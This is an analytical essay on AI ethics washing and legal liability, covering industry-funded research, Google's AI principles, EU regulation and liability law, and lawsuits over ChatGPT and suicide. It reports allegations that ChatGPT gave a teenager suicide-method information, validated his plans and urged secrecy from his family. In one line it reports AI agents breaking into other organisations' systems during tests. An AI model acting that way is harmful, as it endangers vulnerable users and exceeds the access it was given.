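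Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, published in 2021. After research in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies paid for studies that helped keep the link in doubt. The Abdallas looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

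That is good evidence that industry funding is common at leading universities. It does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because much of it paid for technical work and the Abdallas did not compare the findings of researchers who had taken it with those of researchers who had not. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made that comparison for tobacco in 1998, when they examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Lawsuits also forced the cigarette companies to release internal documents describing their strategy. Neither kind of evidence has appeared for AI ethics as a field.

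In one well-known counterexample from 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, including Microsoft's, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Campaigners used the results to argue for legal limits on face recognition. Gebru later joined Google and lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute is better evidence of a company's power over research than a list of grants is, though it concerns an employee and not a university professor.

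Nissenbaum was writing about accountability for computer systems in 1996, before Google existed, so the industry did not invent the subject either. "Industry money" can mean several things. The fund that supported the Moral Machine began in 2017 with $27 million, most of it from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. That money came from technology fortunes, but not from the carmakers whose products the Moral Machine was about.

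Ochigame offers some separate evidence for the claim about law. California was considering software that estimates whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame reports that researchers at the Media Lab objected to draft recommendations from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, because the draft treated the software's faults as technical problems that better data could solve. This is a first-hand account of an attempt to steer a policy debate towards moderate rules.

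Later events fit the theory less well. In its 2019 report, the partnership set out ten requirements, said such tools largely failed to meet them, and advised against using the tools to detain people until they did. The report left room for a technical solution, as Ochigame would predict, but no company selling the software would have welcomed it. California's legislature had already passed its law in 2018, and voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum.

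Companies have more direct ways to influence a law. In 2020 Washington State passed an act allowing public agencies to use face recognition under certain conditions. Microsoft supported it, the senator who sponsored it worked for Microsoft, and civil liberties groups that wanted a moratorium opposed it. Ochigame expects companies to prefer this kind of moderate law. However, Microsoft got it by taking part in politics, and one can explain the result without mentioning ethics research.

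### What the principles did to Google's liability

Google could decide what to build and for whom, and in April 2026 it signed an agreement that gave up part of its power to prevent misuse. The Pentagon decides how to use the models and shares with Google the duty to avoid unlawful harm. Employees raised the ethical question in 2018, and Google answered it by writing its AI principles. It cited those principles in 2024 when staff and journalists asked about Israel.

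It is much harder to name a binding rule that the principles weakened. Governments were discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations when Google published the principles, and they still have not agreed on one, but disagreement among states is enough to explain that. No legislator is known to have dropped a bill because Google had promised restraint. No public record seems to connect a particular injury to Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks, so there is no victim's claim that the principles could have defeated. On this evidence, the principles existed alongside legal liability without displacing it.

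The principles affected accountability for a time. Between 2018 and 2025, an employee or a reporter could compare a contract with a published ban and ask Google to explain the difference. Neither could enforce the ban or restore it after Google removed it. Turner now wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

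## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to liability law

In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. One of the experts warned that year that companies use ethics debates to delay laws, a claim that can be checked against what followed. By the end of 2024 the European Union had adopted a binding AI Act and a directive that makes software companies liable for defective products. It also considered a law to help people prove in court that an AI system had harmed them through someone's fault, but that proposal failed in 2025.

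### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. According to slides that Metzinger (2019) showed at the European Parliament, its 52 members included 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers, including Metzinger. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count the industry's lobbying associations along with the companies, which brings the total to 26 members, half the group. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an AI specialist in the group.

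*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check the declarations for conflicts of interest. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that belonged to the expert group and criticised the industry's dominance there, also received money from technology companies.

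Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up *red lines*, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger says industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, made sure it was. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

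The final text does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". It lists such uses as concerns and asks organisations to weigh conflicting principles and document the trade-offs. This is a small-scale example of dilemma framing, because a company that wants to score citizens would have nothing to discuss if the practice were forbidden, but it can always document trade-offs.

Academics also pressed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Only a footnote remained, in which some members call such risks possible and many others call them unrealistic.

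### Metzinger's charge and the replies

Metzinger attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article as soon as they came out. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes his accusation that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group rejected, and shared his disappointment. Metzinger still called the guidelines' basis in European fundamental rights "excellent", though Wagner had criticised it as an escape from regulation.

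Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Under this definition, the organisers must intend one of these effects. The deleted red lines are good evidence that companies shaped the text, but not that any law was delayed as a result.

Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group, which also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI and distribute research money, interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. The pause suited Digitaleurope's members, since the association saw little need for stricter laws. The group still published its recommendations in June 2019, so the known delay was some months within an advisory body. The recommendations called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, one of the red lines the same group had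 just softened.

The Commission does not seem to have answered Metzinger in public. The guidelines include a disclaimer that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation, which could serve as a reply to an accusation about motives. But a debate can delay a law whatever its organisers intended.

Other members saw different problems. Pachl agreed that industry was too dominant and wanted the debate to move on to legislation, including liability. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna, thought the work had mainly shown how much research was still needed on explaining AI decisions. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it published a White Paper on regulating AI in February 2020. They said many members were disappointed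 by a paper that was "too vague, too soon". Since they thought this step towards legislation came too early, they were not complaining that ethics had held it back.

Metzinger had an interest of his own. His slides proposed spending 12.5 per cent of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network of universities. Klöver and Fanta put the EU's planned AI investment at €20 billion, and if he meant that sum, ethicists and their universities would have received €2.5 billion. He also demanded binding and enforceable rules, so he wanted more than discussion. In 2019 he had dismissed talk of "trustworthy AI" as decoration for an investment strategy, but in Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he defended the European approach. He called its basic idea exactly right and hoped that trustworthy technology would give Europe an advantage over China and the United States.

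### What the AI Act took over and what it left out

At the start of 2020, a Project Syndicate article argued that the push for ethical AI had shifted debate away from lawmaking, citing the expert group as an example. But Ursula von der Leyen had already promised AI legislation in July 2019, shortly before she became president of the Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

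In the memorandum that accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wrote that the requirements for risky systems derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The preamble to the final Act lists the guidelines' seven principles. Human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency became legal duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. The Act mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes.

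The red lines also came back, in different states of repair.

| Proposed red line | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Prohibited if it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life |
| Identifying people by their faces | Police may not do this live in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing persons |
| AI that hides what it is | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
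| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act excludes military AI |

Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice. This makes companies accountable in Bovens's sense, but the money goes to the public purse. Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority and demand an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The 2019 guidelines went further on this point. The Commission's summary of them, reproduced by the Barcelona research centre TALP (2019), called for accessible redress.

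The EU has since postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems. Those for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

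The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as justification. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, but victims who want a remedy of their own still have to rely on national law.

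### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing under national fault-based rules. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans but ignores the maker's instructions to recalibrate it each month, and the system misses a patient's tumour. To win, the patient has to prove that the hospital was careless, that its carelessness caused the system to miss the tumour, and that she was treated too late as a result. She may be unable to prove the second point, because it is hard to tell whether a recalibrated system would have found the tumour.

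The proposal offered her two legal tools, summarised by the law firm Wiggin. Under *disclosure of evidence*, a court could order the hospital or the maker to hand over evidence about a high-risk system if her claim was plausible, and could presume that they had breached their duty of care if they refused. Under the *presumption of causation*, once she had shown that the hospital was at fault and that its fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court would presume that it had. She would still have had to prove that the missed tumour harmed her, and the hospital could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a recalibrated system misses the same tumour.

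A hospital that had followed the instructions would have owed her nothing, because the directive did not introduce strict liability. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, so the Commission's proposal already offered victims less than Parliament wanted.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Stack found the decision in an annex, where the Commission added that it would consider whether to make another proposal. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, mentions both disagreement and calls for simpler digital regulation. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran thinks the main motive was economic competitiveness, the subject of Mario Draghi's influential 2024 report for the Commission, but also mentions opposition within EU institutions.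 The announcement came during an AI summit in Paris where, Mondaq notes, von der Leyen spoke of cutting red tape.

According to HR Policy Global's *EU*, industry groups welcomed the withdrawal, while Axel Voss, the centre-right German MEP steering the directive through Parliament, feared that national liability rules would diverge. The industry's welcome shows what it wanted, but not how much it influenced the outcome. Lawyers' readings of the Commission's motives are weaker evidence than its internal papers would be. Still, none of these accounts mentions an unresolved ethical question as a reason for withdrawing the directive.

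### The revised Product Liability Directive

On the day it proposed the AI Liability Directive, the Commission also proposed to replace the EU's 1985 product liability rules. That second proposal became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which defines software as a product and covers products that companies first market or put into use after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, but a victim still has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

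Only individuals can claim compensation, although their heirs can take over a claim and organisations can sue on their behalf. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. The maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the maker is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative.

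A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since outsiders rarely know how an AI system works, the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered; or
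- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the system works internally. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. Both devices from the withdrawn directive therefore remain available in another form, but only to victims of defective products.

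Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties makes the presumption about safety rules less useful, because a victim in 2027 cannot rely on a company's breach of a duty that does not yet apply. She can still rely on a breach of other safety rules, or ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results.

Several clauses of the directive block familiar ways of avoiding responsibility. A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service, which addresses the barrier Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. A manufacturer also cannot pay a victim less because a third party was careless too. If a European court found the Tesla in the Florida case defective, the company would owe the victims their full loss instead of a third of it, and would have to seek the driver's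 share from him. It would probably still pay less in total than in Florida, because the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also addresses Matthias's responsibility gap. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes a user's lapse of concentration. The maker of a driver-assistance system would therefore find it hard to rely entirely on the driver's inattention as a defence.

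Companies can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has abolished this defence. The defence may matter a great deal for AI. If someone is hurt by a system that learned to do something new, the company will use it and the injured person will cite the preamble. Courts have yet to decide how the two fit together.

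They will also have to decide how to distinguish software from information, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice might cite that case. The injured user would reply that a chatbot is software that produces the advice itself, and that the directive covers damage software causes when it runs.

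### One injury and one rejected application

The delivery-robot company from the opening example can illustrate who gains from the new directive. Suppose it operates in an EU country that has adopted the new rules and first put its robots into use in January 2027. A robot knocks down a woman and breaks her hip. That same month, the company's recruitment software, bought from a supplier, rejects a 58-year-old applicant because of his age. He would otherwise have got the job.

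| Loss | Can the victim claim under the new directive? |
|---|---|
| Her medical care, €14,000 | Yes |
| Her lost wages, €9,000 | Yes |
| Her phone, used for work and private calls, €700 | Yes |
| Her laptop, used only for work, €1,500 | No |
| Her pain and suffering | As far as national law compensates it |
| His lost salary, €20,000 | No |
| The insult of being rejected for his age | No |

She can claim €23,700 plus any compensation for pain. Under the old rules she would have had to bear the first €500 of her property damage. The new directive drops this threshold (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Her lawyers can ask for the engineers' report on the sensors, and if the company withholds it after a court order, the court will presume that the robot was defective. The report would also defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the fault.

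The company could still argue that the public is not entitled to expect a robot that never hits anyone, and that society has yet to decide how much safety it wants. The directive leaves some room for this argument, because its standard is what the public at large may expect. But the court has to decide at trial how much safety that is, and it cannot postpone the woman's claim until society has decided. A robot that fails to detect people who crouch at dusk would be hard to defend on any reasonable view of what pedestrians may expect.

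The directive gives the applicant no compensation for the rejection itself. Its preamble lists discrimination and purely financial loss among the kinds of damage that do not trigger liability by themselves. If the rejection made him clinically depressed, he could try to claim for the depression, but he would have to persuade a court that the software was unsafe as well as unfair.

He can sue the company under EU equality law, which requires the employer to show that there was no discrimination once he presents facts that suggest it. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave Galina Meister, a rejected applicant, no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else or why, although a court could hold the employer's silence against it. The withdrawn directive would have let a court order both the employer and the software supplier to disclose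 evidence about the system, so its withdrawal hurts him much more than it hurts the woman with the broken hip.

Even she may have to wait, depending on where she lives. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and until it does, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline of 9 December 2026.

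### Whether ethics delayed the law or prepared it

By October 2026 the argument about liability had reopened. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes "we never call it innovative", and that people hold its maker liable.

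The new directive already gives consumers injured by defective software what Van Sparrentak asked for, but it would do little about the incidents that prompted the debate. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. The directive also usually would not cover a model that a laboratory is still testing in the United States, because such a model has usually not been marketed or put into use in the EU. Van Sparrentak wanted an act that also covered testing and development.

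Critics argue that the guidelines delayed regulation. The interrupted discussion of laws in 2018 supports them, and even a few months can matter to a company with a product to sell. But they would need to show that the Commission proposed the AI Act later than it otherwise would have. Von der Leyen promised legislation three months after the guidelines appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ethics debate had weakened support for it. However, she then published a White Paper for consultation instead of the law she had promised for her first 100 days. No known document attributes that choice to the ethics debate, and regulating a technology across 27 countries takes time anyway.

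The evidence better supports the view that the guidelines prepared the way for the AI Act, since the Commission itself traced the Act's requirements to them. The guidelines contributed little to the new product liability rules, which grew out of a separate review of the 1985 directive. The EU justifies these rules on practical grounds, such as doubt about whether software was a product and the difficulty victims had in obtaining evidence.

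The five test questions therefore have different answers for regulation and for liability. In the terms set out at the start, the debate led to binding regulation but ran beside liability. The companies that build and use AI systems could prevent harm, and the EU's legislators could require them to. The Commission started the ethical debate and appointed the group, and companies used their seats to weaken its text. The EU was considering several binding rules. The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive passed, though the EU later postponed parts of the Act, and the AI Liability Directive failed. There is direct evidence that the debate contributed to the AI Act, but none that it contributed to the AI Liability Directive's failure. Regulators can enforce the Act, whereas nobody could enforce the guidelines.

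The AI Act may have weakened the case for liability in another way. Wiggin notes that once the Act and the Product Liability Directive existed, people began to ask whether the AI Liability Directive was still necessary. In October 2026 Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of Parliament, opposed new liability rules, arguing that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, repeatedly said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Both used the Act as a reason not to pass a law that would compensate people harmed by AI, although the Act itself provides no compensation.

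## ChatGPT and suicide: OpenAI's public reasoning and its court defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three weeks later Altman published a post about the conflict between protecting teenagers and respecting users' freedom and privacy. In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued instead that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that he had misused the chatbot.

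### Altman's post and the expert council

Altman's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) opens with "Some of our principles are in conflict". The post appeared on 16 September, during a US Senate hearing on chatbots and mental health, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025).

Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects conversations with doctors and lawyers, although staff might still review threats to someone's life. He also wants adults to be free to use ChatGPT as they like within broad limits. By default it should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even for a story. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact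 the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

This is dilemma framing, but it is more candid than the delivery-robot company's reply. Altman says what OpenAI has decided, rather than leaving the decision to society, and accepts that some people will disagree. But he writes only about what the company will do from now on. He mentions neither Adam Raine nor the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's rules before Adam died, so readers learn about a hard choice but not about an earlier decision that someone might criticise.

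Altman had described the problem differently a few days earlier, in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He made a rough estimate, based on the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to it about suicide and still died. The Raines' lawyers object that he speaks of failing to save people, while they accuse ChatGPT of contributing to a death. The difference matters legally because Americans generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but a company has duties concerning the safety of its own product.

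In October 2025 OpenAI set up a Council on Well-Being and AI with eight outside experts, and said that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The Raines' lawyers complain that none of them is an expert in suicide prevention. This may overlook Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who has studied how social media posts reveal suicidal thoughts. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the council helped with a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify. As with the boards at Google and Axon, nothing suggests that the council can block a release.

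### The defence in court

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its central claim that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said he had told the chatbot about having had suicidal thoughts for several years. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, TechSpot reports. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes OpenAI's further argument that other people had failed to respond to his obvious distress.

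| | Altman's post | OpenAI's answer in court |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Principles "in conflict" | A death that ChatGPT did not cause |
| A teenager who talks about suicide | Needs "significant protection" | Broke the terms of use |
| Who should act | OpenAI, by estimating users' ages and contacting parents | Adam, by heeding warnings, and the people around him |
| ChatGPT's safeguards | Need strengthening for teenagers | Directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times |

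OpenAI treated a teenager's talk of suicide as a problem for its designers in September and as a breach of contract by the teenager in November. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can want to protect teenagers better and still deny that it caused a particular death. OpenAI's lawyers also had a reason to list every possible defence, because a defendant may lose the right to use one it leaves out.

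OpenAI's arguments about misuse and its terms of use face legal obstacles. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI had written detailed instructions on how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it evidently foresaw them. Californian courts also generally don't let sellers use their terms to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers, and minors can cancel most contracts they make. A jury may still reduce the damages if it finds that Adam was partly at fault, though it would judge him by the standard expected of a 16-year-old.

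On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which expressed sympathy and said the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal, and it later said the family wanted to keep only some of them secret. In February 2026 it asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court. That is a fair request, but OpenAI was now presenting the case as a factual dispute that a court can settle, and no longer as a conflict between principles.

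### How the rules for ChatGPT changed

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, focuses on decisions OpenAI made before Adam died. From 2022, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with a published rulebook called the Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to let people with mental health problems "feel heard and understood" and suggest crisis services, but not "change or quit the conversation".

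In February 2025 OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off the Model Spec's list of disallowed content and dealt with them in a section on taking extra care. ChatGPT still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm. But according to the complaint, it gave Adam information about methods, validated his plans and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

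The complaint overstates how strict the earlier guidelines were. It says they ruled out any discussion of suicide, but the passage it reproduces covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A user who only says he is in despair is not asking for such content. There is also good reason to keep such a user talking, since research has generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts does not make those thoughts worse. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and refer the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. Experts may disagree about how long a chatbot should continue such a conversation, but that disagreement does not justify helping with a suicide plan.

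### What each legal claim requires

The Raines are suing under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability applies to products, not services, so for those claims they must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product.

The family can then prove a design defect in two ways. First, they can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. A jury can decide this without weighing privacy against safety, because few parents would expect a homework helper to assist with a suicide. Second, the jury can compare the design's risks with its benefits. If the family shows that the design caused the death, California law requires OpenAI to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

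Altman's principles are relevant to that comparison. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot that refuses every mention of suicide would fail novelists, bereaved people and lonely people who want to talk. But the jury would also consider whether a safer design was feasible, which is mostly a question of fact. According to the complaint, ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. OpenAI could reply that recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than judging the state of mind of someone who may be writing fiction.

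The failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew, or could have known, and what it told users and parents. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family's lawyers will want to know when it learned this. They cite safety tests on requests for self-harm instructions, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single prompts but 73.5 per cent on conversations of several turns.

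OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, so the score does not prove what the company knew when it launched GPT-4o or when Adam died. The two scores may also come from tests of unequal difficulty. Still, the company could have run longer tests before the launch, since long conversations are a normal use of a chatbot. It would also struggle to use freedom as a reason for withholding a warning, because a warning helps people choose for themselves.

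The negligence claims depend mainly on whether OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have. The family alleges that Altman cut months of safety testing and overruled the safety team to release GPT-4o sooner. Emails and test records can show how much testing OpenAI planned, how much it did and who objected, although reasonable people may disagree about how much is enough. The same evidence could support punitive damages.

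All these claims require proof of causation, and that is where OpenAI's defence is strongest. ChatGPT need only have been a substantial factor in Adam's death, not the only one. But he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and he told it he had sought help from people around him. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which relieves others of liability, though they make exceptions.

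Both sides cite numbers that are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the original complaint counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, about six times as often as Adam did. The complaint's count could include referrals to crisis lines, and a hundred referrals do not cancel out a reply that helped him plan his suicide, so the jury will have to read the conversations.

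### The strongest case for OpenAI

OpenAI faces a real conflict between privacy and safety, since people are suing it over both. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI should have told the authorities about the shooter after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning". Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by users who say the company misled them about privacy, because workers at other companies read their conversations.

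A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to alert someone whenever a user seems suicidal. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. It had earlier estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, which would be about 1.35 million people. A detector that found all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of everyone else would still flag about 1.8 million people by mistake, more than half of everyone it flagged. If OpenAI called a parent or the police each time, it would reveal the private conversations of many people who were in no danger.

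The same detector could do much less harm if it only changed ChatGPT's answers. A novelist flagged by mistake would lose some help with a scene, but nobody else would read the conversation. Most of what the Raines say ChatGPT should have done differently involves only its answers. Altman puts safety first for teenagers, so OpenAI's own principles leave little to debate about a user it knows is 16. Whether OpenAI knew or should have known Adam's age is another question of fact. He had asked ChatGPT about his schoolwork and the driving rules for teenagers.

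Openness about a trade-off can also make a company easier to hold to account. The Raines' lawyers could trace how ChatGPT's rules changed partly because OpenAI had published the Model Spec. They quote OpenAI's admission in it that some requests involve "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm" as evidence that the company recognised the danger. If OpenAI had kept its reasoning secret, the lawyers might have needed a court order to get it.

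The law can therefore give companies a reason to say less. California tries to avoid a similar problem by preventing plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence. But in 1974 the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, so the Raines may be able to cite the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after they sued.

### How OpenAI talks about ethics

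*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studies what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. It covers 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. It uses software to count words related to 75 concepts and to group phrases with similar meanings. It also examines the passages that mention ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

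Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the web articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. The article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new compliance officer and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI filed under "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 checked.

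Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which favours technical staff over social scientists and affected communities, and that their results show significant ethics washing. Their counts support the first conclusion better than the second. Ethics washing involves displaying ethical concern, and a company that rarely mentions ethics displays little of it. Talk of safety could serve the same purpose, but to show that it did, Wilfley and colleagues would have to compare OpenAI's words with its conduct or with a rule it avoided.

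Word counts can also mislead. The word "policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, but mostly in the technical sense of a program's rule for choosing actions. Altman's post discusses an ethical conflict at length without using the word "ethics", so a search for that word would have missed it even if the study had run two months longer.

### The Character.AI ruling

The first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death like Adam's concerned Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. This defence depends on a contested value and could defeat a claim no matter how careless the company had been.

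In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept the companies' free-speech argument at that early stage. Futurism quotes her finding that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots). She did dismiss a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Conway had only refused to decide the speech question in the companies' favour before hearing the evidence, though Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, took the ruling to mean that a chatbot's output is not protected speech.

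The judge also let Garcia treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The Raines make a similar argument about ChatGPT, but a Florida federal judge's ruling does not bind a California court. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide them.

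### The lawsuits against OpenAI in late 2026

In November 2025, seven more lawsuits followed the Raines', alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined twelve cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge was in place to manage them all. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The court delayed the cases for procedural reasons unrelated to any debate about values.

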